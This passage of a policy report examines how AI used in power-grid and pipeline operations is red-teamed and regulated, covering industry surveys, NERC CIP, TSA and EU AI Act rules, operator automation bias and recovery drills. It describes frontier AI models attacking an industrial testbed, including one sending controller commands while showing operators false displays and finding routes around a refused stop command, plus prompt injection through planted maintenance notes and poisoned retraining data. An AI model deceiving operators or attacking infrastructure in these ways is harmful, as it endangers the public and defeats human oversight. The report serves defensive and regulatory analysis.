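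The parent survey collected responses in the last quarter of 2025 from 225 people in security, IT, compliance and risk jobs around the world. Centiment, a market research company, took part in the work. About 97 per cent of respondents worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees, so the survey included few small municipal utilities or rural cooperatives. Including more of them would probably lower the rate. According to a disclaimer at the end, AI analysed the data and helped to generate the text.

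Kiteworks also has a commercial interest in the answer, since its brief recommends central gateways for AI data and better encryption, which are close to the data-protection products it sells. The 9 per cent figure is not from the company's latest data, because Kiteworks (2026) reports a follow-up survey of 459 people in the second quarter of 2026. The safest reading of the original figure is that two of 22 energy respondents reported some form of AI red teaming in late 2025. Nobody appears to have published a reliable red-teaming rate for AI in grid or pipeline operations.

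### When AI is the attacker

The tests that attracted most attention in 2026 measured AI models' ability to attack industrial systems, not their resistance to attack. In October, Booz Allen used advanced AI models to attack an industrial testbed in its Chantilly laboratory, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. The testbed represented a manufacturing plant and had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, sensors, a SCADA platform and a robotic arm. The models received the network boundaries in advance but no engineering documents or OT guidance.

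The models reached all eight goals that Booz Allen had set, and in the last test one of them took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model went from the network's perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The rules required a person's approval before any physical action. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity, and one controller at first rejected a stop command, but the models often found another route.

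Eight out of eight is the number of goals reached, not the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The listed targets were controllers, operator screens and machinery and included no AI, so a grid company would learn nothing about its own forecasting model from the results.

According to Pogorelec, the models mostly relied on the devices' own protocols and on default passwords, as a skilled engineer could. They combined work that used to take several specialists days. A red team therefore now needs a better reason to exclude an attack than that few people would know how to carry it out.

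The SPADES project shows how an AI agent that reduces an attacker's effort could change a result. Siemens's simulated attacker had a fixed limit on effort, measured in points, and one type of action used 14 points. With a hypothetical limit of 56 points, an attacker can take four such actions. If an AI agent halves the effort, the attacker can take eight, and the search can reach attacks that were previously beyond the limit. Siemens's specialists set the point values between 2020 and 2023.

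Testers should treat an adaptive attacker as the normal case, because when a change to an operator display had no effect, one of Booz Allen's models diagnosed the failure and tried again. The same model identified a way to send commands to controllers while showing operators false information. Most published tests of grid AI falsify either the data or the messages, and few combine this with real changes to the equipment.

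A test that credits the assistant with catching an attack should also record when it did so, because an intruder who needs 16 minutes can finish before a nightly report shows anything unusual. AI can speed up defenders' work too. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) used an AI system called ALOHA to reconstruct an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water treatment plant in three hours, a job that would typically take weeks. A utility could use such a tool to repeat a complicated attack after each change to its defences.

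Other tests suggest that an attacker does not need the best model. The security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial systems and asked them to plan attacks on those systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. The best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer monitoring its use, succeeded in 36.2 per cent.

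Five independent attempts, each with a 36.2 per cent chance of producing a good plan, give an 89 per cent chance of at least one, about the same as a single attempt with one of the top three. The attacker would still have to recognise which plan was good, and attempts at the same hard target may all fail for the same reason. Frenos also did not carry out the plans, and a plan that looks sound can fail if a controller refuses a command, as one briefly did in Chantilly.

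The software around a model also affects the results. Booz Allen's earlier test, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), measured how well 18 models could attack ordinary computer networks. Claude Mythos scored 80 and was the only one to take over a network from outside without a stolen password, while Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Booz Allen then gave Sonnet 5 additional attack software, and the result undercut the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Frenos used a relatively simple setup, and its co-founder told reporters that better software could have given its models a greater advantage.

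*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers research in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use. In May 2026 the security company Dragos described an intruder who used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector management system as a possible route to operational technology, but Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls.

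None of this gives an attacker the exact grid model that many studies of false data injection assume. Mapping a network of devices is a different task from calculating which readings must change together, and Booz Allen's goals did not include that calculation. But Xiao and Weng's attacker needed only past measurements, not a grid map, and an intruder who reaches a utility's data historian may find years of them.

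## What the rules require operators to test

Taking part in the federal testbeds is voluntary, but many electricity and pipeline companies are legally required to test their systems. The North American rules deal with computer security and affect an AI model only when it runs on a computer or network they cover. The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system itself and places most of its duties on the supplier.

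| Rules | Who must act | What they must test | How often | Who tests | AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid standard CIP-010-4 (binding) | Companies with high- or medium-impact grid systems | Security weaknesses, and security controls after certain changes | Every 15 months, with a more demanding test every 36 months for high-impact systems | The company or its contractor | No |
| US pipeline security directives (binding) | Pipeline companies that the government has designated as critical | Whether their security measures work | Every measure within three years | The company or its contractor | No |
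| EU AI Act, Article 15 and related articles (binding once they apply) | Suppliers of high-risk AI | The AI's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | Usually the supplier | Yes |
| Joint guidance of December 2025 (voluntary) | Nobody | AI systems in OT, including by red teaming | "Regularly" | The operator, with help from suppliers | Yes |

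### Which grid computers the standards cover

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which become binding in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standard closest to red teaming is *CIP-010-4*, which covers configuration changes and vulnerability assessments. It applies to companies that generate, transmit or balance power on the bulk grid, but to distribution companies only for certain equipment, such as systems that automatically disconnect 300 megawatts or more of demand in an emergency. It would not usually cover a controller like the one in the SPADES project, which works on a local network.

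A device counts as a critical grid asset if its failure or misuse would harm the bulk grid's equipment within 15 minutes, according to FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025). A model that switches lines in real time would probably meet that definition, but one that predicts a transformer failure 40 days ahead would not. The standard can still cover the computer that the predictive model runs on if that computer shares a protected network with critical systems.

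Companies then rate their systems as high, medium or low impact. A control centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation, for example, is rated at least medium. CIP-010-4 exempts companies that have only low-impact systems. In March 2026 FERC (2026) approved stronger protections for low-impact systems, but in a separate standard.

Operators must conduct a vulnerability assessment of high- and medium-impact systems at least every 15 months, either "paper or active". A paper assessment reviews documents and settings, while an active one uses tools on the system itself. For medium-impact systems, a paper assessment is always enough to meet this routine requirement. High-impact systems also need an active assessment every 36 months, and a new device generally needs one before operators add it to a high-impact system.

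None of the standard's four requirements mentions AI or requires an independent tester. An operator could pass every assessment for years without anyone testing its monitoring model with a false temperature reading.

### A cloud model that changes overnight

Suppose a transmission company's control room uses a cloud model that monitors transformer temperatures and recommends when to move load elsewhere. The supplier then replaces the model with a version that recommends moving load only when the oil is ten degrees hotter than the previous version required. The product name, the software on the control room's computers and the open network ports all stay the same.

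CIP-010-4 requires the company to keep a baseline for each covered system, listing its operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, network ports, and security patches. When a change departs from the baseline, the company must authorise it, work out beforehand which security controls it could affect, and check afterwards that those controls still work. On a high-impact system, the company must also test the change before or while carefully introducing it to the live system.

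In the example, nothing on the company's list has changed, so the update does not trigger a new test. Operators must also check high-impact systems for unauthorised changes every 35 days, but that check uses the same list and would miss the new model too. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on these standards, also concludes in *AI Change Management for Utilities* (September 2026) that a supplier can change a model's behaviour without changing anything on the baseline list.

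The scheduled assessment still takes place, but it could be up to 15 months away. If the supplier updates the model monthly, the company could use 15 versions between assessments, and the assessment itself might consist of paperwork.

The company could try to treat the supplier's server as one of its own covered systems. The model would then probably appear in the baseline as installed software, and replacing it would trigger the change rules. But those rules require a check of security controls such as network boundaries, passwords and logging, and a new model that warns ten degrees too late could still pass that check.

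Bringing the server under CIP-010-4 could also create a compliance problem. In their 2025 audit report, FERC staff advise companies to consider the compliance risk of using cloud services under that standard. A company therefore has a reason to run the model as an advisory service outside the covered system, where the standard doesn't require testing it.

### The next version of the grid standard

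FERC approved a successor, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, on 19 March 2026, and it becomes mandatory in 2028. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the mandatory date as 1 April, but the formula in FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) seems to point to 1 July. Companies can choose any of three early adoption dates, the first of which fell in late November 2026.

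The new version drops the compulsory baseline and instead requires companies to authorise any change that alters the behaviour of a security control, such as a firewall or a password policy. A model that recommends moving load is not a security control, so replacing it in the cloud still doesn't require authorisation, even though the new wording sounds better suited to AI.

The result is less clear for an AI model that looks for intruders, because the model is itself a security control. NERC's non-binding *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) excludes the routine signature updates that antivirus software uses to recognise new threats, but includes changes to how the software works. A new version of an intrusion-detection model could fit either description, and the standard leaves companies to define which changes count.

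| Change | CIP-010-4, now in force | CIP-010-5, mandatory from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces an advisory model in the cloud | No new test | No new test |
| The company installs a new version of a model on a covered computer | Check of security controls | Check of security controls if the update alters one |
| The company opens a network port for the model | Check of security controls | Check of security controls |
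| A cloud model that detects intruders starts to ignore some traffic | No new test if the baseline is unchanged | Depends on how the company defines the change |

If a utility retrains a model every spring on its own repair records, the program and its version number may stay the same while the learned values change. Someone who had poisoned those records could alter the model's behaviour without changing anything recorded in the CIP-010-4 baseline.

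CIP-010-5 also allows an exception, "per system capability", to the active assessment required every three years. A company that can show a device can't do what the standard requires may use an equally effective alternative. NERC gives the example of a "black box" device with few settings, which could describe some equipment with built-in AI. FERC worried that companies would grant themselves this exception without anybody checking, so it ordered NERC to develop criteria, make companies report each use, and send FERC anonymised totals every year.

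Another new standard, CIP-015-1, requires monitoring inside protected networks. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* describes its approach as "behavioral baselining", where the behaviour is that of network traffic. If the replaced model sends the same kinds of message as before but with different advice in them, this monitoring is unlikely to raise an alarm.

### AI tools in FERC's 2026 audits

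FERC staff published the findings of their 2026 audits on 13 October. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the CIP standards cover. Companies generally controlled the tools but handled their access in different ways. The auditors' examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, not models that forecast demand or operate equipment.

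With these tools, the staff focused mainly on who or what may access critical systems and confidential information about them. Tight access controls limit the damage from prompt injection, but a company could manage access perfectly without learning what the assistant does when it reads a planted maintenance note. The report is also anonymous and covers only several companies, so it gives no industry-wide rate.

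Its other two lessons concern systems that companies had not rated properly. One company ran new generation for more than a year before registering it with NERC. Elsewhere, an affiliate or contractor controlled plants for several generating companies from one place, while each company rated its own systems as low impact. If three companies each have 600 megawatts, each is below the 1,500-megawatt threshold, but a contractor that controls all 1,800 megawatts is above it. One AI controller in that contractor's control centre could affect all three companies, and none of them would have applied CIP-010-4 to it.

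The audit report creates no new standard. *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, suggests that a utility reopen an earlier approval after certain changes, including a new model version, wider permissions, a new data source or the removal of a human approval step. A utility could adopt that list now. Ampyx sells compliance advice, so it benefits if utilities do more of this work, but its list covers the overnight update, which the binding standard does not cover.

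### Pipelines and the security directives

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates pipeline security. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021, it issued two series of security directives. They apply to owners and operators of hazardous-liquid pipelines, natural gas pipelines and liquefied natural gas facilities if TSA has told them that their pipeline or facility is critical.

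The directives define a critical system as any IT or OT system or data whose compromise could disrupt operations. This definition has no 15-minute limit, so it can include slower tools that the grid standard tends to leave out. A compressor optimiser would probably qualify if a false recommendation could interrupt deliveries, and a leak detector might qualify if its false alarms could shut down a line.

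Since 2023 TSA has required companies to assess all their security measures over three years and to report the results annually. They must review their network design every two years. The assessment plan must also include other methods, and TSA's examples are penetration testing of IT systems and exercises by red teams and purple teams (in a purple team, attackers and defenders work together). This requirement is closer to a red-teaming duty than anything in CIP-010-4.

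The directives don't mention AI or require operators to attack it in tests. Their measures of success include network separation, access control and monitoring, so a red team could get into the office network, fail to reach the control room and record a good result without testing the leak detector. That exercise would miss falsified storage readings that hide a leak from a mass-balance check.

TSA writes the directives to expire after about a year and has repeatedly renewed them. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that would also cover railways and some bus companies. A pipeline company therefore has to check which directive is in force and whether a final rule has replaced it before it plans a test.

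### The EU AI Act

Unlike both American regimes, the EU's law lists specific attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also limit the risk that it will train on its own biased outputs.

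The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI "safety components" in the supply of electricity and gas. A safety component is roughly one that protects people or property, or endangers them if it fails. The Act's preamble gives the example of monitoring water pressure, so a model that monitors gas pressure for dangerous conditions would probably count, though a next-day demand forecaster probably would not. The list doesn't mention oil, so these duties may not apply to a leak detector on an oil pipeline, even if they apply to an identical one on a gas pipeline.

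The preamble also excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. Many machine-learning models that detect false grid measurements could fall into that category. If so, the Act would require robustness tests for some models that monitor transformers, but not for the models meant to detect when an attacker has falsified the transformers' readings.

Suppliers must test a high-risk system before they sell it, against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. For electricity and gas, they assess their own compliance without an outside body. The Act sets no minimum number of attacks or maximum error rate, and leaves the detail largely to technical standards. The choice of attacks matters, because Tjhay and colleagues' grid agent withstood some kinds of false data and not others.

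The overnight update could be treated differently here. A supplier must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An update that delays overheating warnings might qualify if it makes the system less accurate or robust. Planned changes that the supplier described in its first assessment do not count as substantial. The operator's main duties are to follow the instructions, keep a competent person in charge, and monitor the system, with no separate duty to red-team it.

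The Act's explicit requirement for adversarial testing applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test their language models for large-scale risks, but they do not have to test them in a particular utility's control room.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for duties on high-risk uses such as electricity and gas supply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Suppliers should check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on either date. The start date also affects older systems, because the Act covers a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date.

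### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on AI in OT with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. This guidance comes closest to describing the tests in this field. The agencies recommend regular AI red teaming, threat models that include adversarial inputs and data poisoning, and repeated checks of models in simulation before deployment.

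They also cover the operator's relationship with the supplier that sent the overnight update. Operators should negotiate contracts that require suppliers to explain the AI in their products, disclose any sign that it can give improper advice, and let the operator switch AI features off. An operator may carry out regular security audits itself or obtain proof that the supplier has done so. A utility with such a contract might learn of the new temperature threshold before a hot afternoon, if the supplier had noticed it.

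All actions under the guidance are voluntary, according to its disclaimer, so an operator that ignores the red-teaming advice breaks no rule. The guidance also sets no interval, minimum test or pass mark for red teaming, which leaves operators to decide how thoroughly to test. The agencies note that international AI standards mostly address office IT rather than OT.

### Should there be a separate duty to test AI?

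The main argument for requiring tests of the model itself is that existing tests examine only the systems around it. If an authorised contractor plants a false maintenance note, the assistant can recommend the wrong action even though every security control works as intended. An overnight update can cause the same problem without an attacker.

A legal duty could also help buyers with little bargaining power. If 50 small utilities use the same model, one test by the supplier would give all of them some information, but none may be an important enough customer to get the supplier to run it.

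Defenders of the existing rules can point out that many attacks on a model begin with an ordinary break-in. The AI models that took over Booz Allen's test plant relied mainly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. A utility that still has default passwords would almost certainly benefit more from changing them than from red-teaming its demand forecaster.

Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. The CIP-010-5 drafting team considered a longer list of changes that would need authorisation, but rejected it because the list would need updating as technology changed. A list of compulsory AI attack tests written a few years ago might have included altered sensor readings but not prompt injection. Without an agreed method or pass mark, companies might also respond to a new testing requirement with only a paper assessment of their AI systems.

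Cost is a serious objection for small operators. Suppose a competent red-team test costs $60,000. That is 3 cents per customer for a utility with 2 million customers, but $4 for a cooperative with 15,000. If every monthly model update required a new test, the cooperative would pay $720,000 a year, or $48 per customer. Free help is also shrinking. CISA is ending six free cybersecurity assessments, and the head of the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, blamed severe budget cuts (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*).

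CIP-010-4 does not apply to many small utilities, because they have only low-impact systems or only local networks. Adding AI tests to that standard would spare them the expense but leave their models untested. Requiring suppliers to do the testing would cover those models, though suppliers would probably pass on some of the cost.

If a red team feeds false temperatures to a model running on live equipment, an operator may disconnect a healthy transformer or miss a real fault during the test. For conventional tests, CIP-010-4 already addresses this risk by letting companies use a separate test environment, as long as they record how it differs from the live system. It allows live testing only in a way that minimises harm.

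The same approach would work for most AI tests. In the transformer example, the company could keep 200 recorded episodes of overheating and normal operation, some with falsified readings, and run them through a copy of each new model before using its advice. The ten-degree delay would show up at once, without anyone touching a transformer. A cloud supplier would have to give notice of the update and keep the old version available for a few days. A small customer may not be able to negotiate those terms.

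A narrow testing duty therefore looks easier to justify than a general one. Regulators could require suppliers to announce changes to models that affect equipment or safety decisions, and require someone to repeat a fixed set of tests before the new version goes into use. Full red-team exercises could happen less often, perhaps when a model gains new permissions or starts to control equipment directly. Repeating old tests won't find new kinds of attack, but it would cover overnight model updates, which can currently reach a North American control room without triggering any test under CIP-010-4.

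## Operators, suppliers and recovery: surfaces the tests leave out

Running 200 recorded episodes through a new model could show that its overheating warning triggers at a temperature ten degrees too high. The test would not show whether the operator on shift would question the late warning, whether the supplier had sent the same fault to every other customer, or how long the control room could manage with the model switched off. Few adversarial tests cover any of this, because people, suppliers and recovery are much harder to test than a model.

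### Whether operators catch wrong advice

TC Energy and CAISO both rely on a person to approve what their AI recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people using an automated aid overlook problems it doesn't flag and also act on its wrong advice. The strength of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

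The published error rates come from other occupations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms after showing them suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

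| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice raised the error rate of even the most experienced group from 18 to 55 per cent. When the advice was right, the three groups were within three percentage points of each other. A control-room exercise in which the assistant is always right might therefore fail to distinguish a veteran from a trainee.

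*Transparent systems, opaque results* tested an automated aid called Caskade, which recommended one of two manoeuvres. Participants followed its advice 75.3 per cent of the time when it was correct and about half the time when it was wrong. (The study reports 56.6 per cent for wrong advice, but its breakdown by direction gives 45.9 and 53.8 per cent, which cannot average 56.6.) Making the aid more transparent did not help. People followed wrong advice 60.6 per cent of the time with the transparent version and 51.3 per cent with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be chance.

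Other results are less worrying. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9 per cent of 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 3.9 per cent of cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. But these appear to be shares of everyone in each sample, including people who received correct advice, so the rate among those who received wrong advice would be higher. The experiment also didn't test whether people miss a problem when the AI gives no warning, as could happen if an attacker suppressed an overheating alarm.

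*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers one reason why the results vary. Many studies that found automation bias recruited online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The studies that gave experts a task from their own job found much weaker automation bias, or none.

The lower rates may not apply to control-room operators, even though they are experts doing their own job. The radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues were also experts doing a familiar task, and wrong advice still misled them. Nobody seems to have published a comparable error rate for grid or pipeline operators.

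Some experiments come close to testing whether operators accept wrong AI advice. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. One group handled alarms with an on-screen procedure, and the other also had a box of AI suggestions. That design can show whether suggestions help, but a test of automation bias would also need wrong suggestions. Researchers have also tested licensed nuclear operators in simulator scenarios with deliberately false indicators, but no AI adviser was involved. NRT-Bench used fixed rules in place of a human approver.

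Qualified participants are scarce. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, ran three large experiments on common control-room tasks with novices, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator. A utility that lends its operators to a red team has to cover their shifts, and it may object to deceiving them, which a realistic test requires.

Wrong advice may also be rare. With one check every 15 minutes, a supervisor at TC Energy could receive at most 96 recommendations a day. Suppose one in 1,000 is wrong and the supervisor catches about half of the wrong ones. Measuring that catch rate to within ten percentage points would require about 96 wrong recommendations, which would take 1,000 days to occur naturally.

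Testers can plant more errors to get more cases, but an operator who sees bad advice several times an hour may stop trusting the assistant, and the test would then measure how an unusually suspicious person responds. Planting two errors in each of 48 operators' simulator training would give 96 cases without making bad advice seem normal.

### One supplier behind many devices

In *SUN:DOWN*, a report published on 27 March, the security company Forescout (2025) disclosed 46 new weaknesses in solar inverters and the cloud platforms that manage them. Its researchers examined products from six of the ten largest solar suppliers and found the weaknesses in those from three, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. All three suppliers have since fixed them.

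Forescout also catalogued 93 weaknesses that were already public. Only 15 per cent of those affected inverters directly, while 38 per cent were in solar monitoring equipment and 25 per cent in cloud platforms. A secure inverter can still carry out a command from a compromised cloud account. According to Forescout, the new weaknesses could have let an attacker take over a manufacturer's entire fleet of inverters and switch them on and off together.

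A fault shared by many devices is more dangerous than a separate fault in each. Suppose a region has 1,000 inverters and attackers have a 1 per cent chance of hijacking each one this year. If they have to break into each inverter separately, they will probably hijack about ten, too few to disturb the grid. If one cloud account controls all 1,000, they have a 1 per cent chance of hijacking every inverter at once. The expected number is ten in both cases, so a risk assessment based on averages would rate them as equally safe.

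Forescout uses the European grid as an example. Earlier research estimated that an attacker who controlled 4.5 gigawatts could lower the grid's frequency from 50 to 49 hertz, at which point operators must disconnect customers. Europe has about 270 gigawatts of solar capacity, so Forescout calculates that controlling less than 2 per cent of the inverters would be enough.

That figure assumes the panels are at full output. At 30 per cent, the attacker would need 4.5 of 81 gigawatts, or nearly 6 per cent of the inverters, and at night switching off solar panels would achieve nothing. The effect also depends on how much emergency generation is available and how fast it starts. Forescout sells tools that detect such weaknesses, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. But a few manufacturers dominate the market, so even 6 per cent is not a large share.

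A takeover of this kind could exceed the limit of the SPADES controller, which was effective with up to roughly 40 per cent of inverter capacity compromised. If one brand supplies 60 per cent of the inverters on a local grid, an attacker who controls that brand's cloud is past that limit. None of the nine attacks that Siemens's search produced started in a manufacturer's cloud.

AI software can spread a fault in the same way. If 30 utilities use one supplier's model to monitor their transformers, a flawed, unannounced update could delay overheating warnings at all of them on the same night. Neighbouring utilities that normally help each other in an emergency might then all need help at once.

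In 2026, the SANS Institute, which trains and certifies security staff, asked 696 industrial security professionals what would happen if their main automation supplier disappeared overnight. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 58 per cent said they would have to stop operating within a year, and 10 per cent said they could continue indefinitely. The most common estimate for switching suppliers was one to three years. Only 20 per cent had a fully functional programme for managing cyber risk in their supply chain.

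Forescout's research tested suppliers but not an AI model that depends on their devices. Permission to test both together is hard to get. A utility can authorise an attack on its own network, but not on a cloud platform that also serves other companies and thousands of households, where a mistake could switch off equipment in several countries.

A simulation avoids that problem. The testers could make every device from one manufacturer fail or send false readings at the same time and watch what the utility's AI does. They would need a grid model and a list of devices by manufacturer, but not access to the manufacturer's systems.

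### Checks that share their data

A utility that does not fully trust an assistant can add a second safety check on the assistant's actions before they take effect. But Xia showed on a simulated distribution grid that such a check can approve a wrong action when it relies on the same corrupted data as the assistant.

Two independent checks that each miss 10 per cent of wrong actions would together miss 1 per cent. If the checks instead rely on the same falsified sensor, they will tend to miss the same actions, and the combined rate could be close to 10 per cent. Testing each check separately would give the same two figures in both cases.

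The same problem affects human checks. An operator who doubts the transformer model might check the temperature on another screen, but if both use the same sensor, the second screen adds no new evidence. A technician at the transformer with a handheld thermometer would provide an independent reading.

A red team that attacks only the model has no reason to find out where each safeguard gets its information. To find out, the team has to trace readings back through historians, network links and suppliers' clouds, which may belong to several departments and companies. This tracing is safe because it doesn't involve attacking anything. For each safeguard, the team lists the sensors, links and records behind it and identifies any that also supply the AI. It can then falsify those shared sources in a simulator to see whether any safeguard still works.

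### Noticing the fault and disconnecting the AI

One reason Tjhay and colleagues gave for not attacking their grid agent's model was that its owner could quickly restore or retrain it. Before that can happen, someone has to notice that the model is wrong.

Companies are often slow to notice even ordinary intrusions. Respondents to the 2026 SANS survey found 41 per cent of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years. According to Hinton, human operators noticed 20 per cent of the incidents and dedicated OT monitoring tools detected 38 per cent. Dragos found that 30 per cent of its 2025 cases began with only a hunch that something was wrong. In most cases, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, nobody had recorded the network data needed to confirm an attack.

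A misled AI model could be harder to notice than ransomware, which locks screens and displays a ransom demand, because the model keeps running and its output looks normal. The best clue may be a mismatch between that output and another source, such as a customer's meter or an oil sample, and staff will find it only if they routinely compare the two.

Disconnecting an AI system that only gives advice can be as simple as closing a window, provided no other software uses its output. But if the system controls equipment and has changed the settings of several hundred inverters, disconnecting it may leave them all at the last values it sent, which could be harmful. The utility therefore needs safe default settings and a way to send them that does not depend on the AI or the compromised supplier.

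Most published attacks end before recovery begins. NRT-Bench, for example, ends a run just when operators would start trying to restore the lost safety function. Tjhay and colleagues measured recovery times, but nobody in their simulation could switch the agent off.

### Running by hand for 48 hours

The same SANS survey found that only 15 per cent of industrial sites could run by hand for more than two days, a figure widely reported in November 2026. The survey's author, Jason Christopher, presented the results on 10 November in the SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026).

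*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey that asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without central control systems such as SCADA. Of the respondents, 15 per cent said they were fully capable, 34 per cent said they were partially capable, and 40 per cent did not know. Among those who gave a definite answer, the fully capable share was therefore about 25 per cent.

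These are opinions from many industries, and few respondents are likely to have tried it. Losing SCADA is also much worse than losing one AI model. A utility whose demand-forecasting model fails still has its measurements, its controls and probably last year's forecasting method. The survey suggests that many organisations have never found out what their staff can do without the usual tools, but it doesn't show that 85 per cent of sites depend on AI.

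Two other SANS results are consistent because they measure different things. In an earlier SANS Institute survey, 56 per cent of organisations had an exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. A company could practise such a plan for an afternoon and still be unable to keep operating for two days.

In 2026 SANS also asked senior security executives what would happen if attackers fully compromised their office IT. Every executive who answered expected production to continue, 38 per cent indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62 per cent temporarily on manual controls. Losing office IT is a milder problem than losing SCADA, and SANS does not say how many executives replied, so the gap suggests that executives are overconfident but does not prove it.

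Hinton reports that 29 per cent of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16 per cent have never formally tested them. The previous year's results were similar. In *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, Christopher (2025) found that about a third of organisations tested or simulated the recovery of operational technology and 21 per cent ran red-team or purple-team exercises on it.

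The people who would do the manual work are often missing from the drills. According to Zorz, the executives said that office IT security staff must attend 83 per cent of their incident exercises, while plant managers and front-line operators must attend 58 per cent.

Among organisations that test every year and include their control systems in continuity planning, 46 per cent believe they could restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27 per cent of all respondents. Practice may well speed up recovery, but better-funded organisations may also be more likely to practise, and all these recovery times are estimates. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell monitoring tools.

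A realistic two-day drill is expensive because it covers four 12-hour shifts, and on a live grid it is somewhat dangerous because it means operating without automatic controls that protect real customers. A simulator avoids the danger but leaves out the drive to a remote substation, the busy telephone line and much of the fatigue.

AI may make the problem worse over time. In experiments on supervisory control, people whose automated aid had done most of the work struggled when they had to return to manual operation. Five years after a utility replaces a manual task with an AI controller, only a few veterans may remember how to do it by hand. In the 2026 SANS survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk.

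Smaller drills are more practical for AI. A control room could switch off its outage assistant for one quiet shift every three months, with the most experienced operator off duty, and record how many requests the remaining staff process and how many mistakes they make. If the AI controls equipment, the team would first rehearse in a simulator, including the return to safe default settings. These drills would reveal a missing procedure or a forgotten password before an attacker does, but they would not show how staff cope in a storm.

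### The grid's resilience as the measure

Saman Zonouz, who leads a Georgia Tech lab on the security of systems that combine computers and physical equipment, thinks recovery should be central to any judgement of grid AI. In Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), Zonouz says "the right frame is resilience". Nobody can build a model that never fails, so the goal is a grid that keeps operating safely when an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it.

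A utility whose model scores better in tests can still suffer more harm from attacks, because the harm also depends on how quickly staff respond. Suppose that at two utilities a successful attack cuts off 2,000 customers until staff notice and take over. The first utility's model resists 90 per cent of attempts, but its staff have never practised and need ten hours. The second utility's model resists only 50 per cent, but its staff need 30 minutes. An average attempt causes 120,000 customer-minutes of lost service at the first utility (10 per cent of 2,000 customers for 600 minutes) and 30,000, a quarter as much, at the second.

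This works only if harm builds up gradually. If the attack destroys a large transformer within minutes, a quick takeover prevents little of the damage, and the 90 per cent model protects much better. The second utility's staff would also have to step in five times as often, and each handover could introduce a new mistake. The case for resilience is therefore strongest where operators have time to act, as they often do with gas pressure.

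Resilience is also harder to put in a contract. A supplier can promise that its model will resist a specified set of attacks, but it can't promise how quickly a customer's night shift will notice a fault. The utility has to test how quickly its staff notice faults itself, and a regulator who asked only for the supplier's results would not see this.

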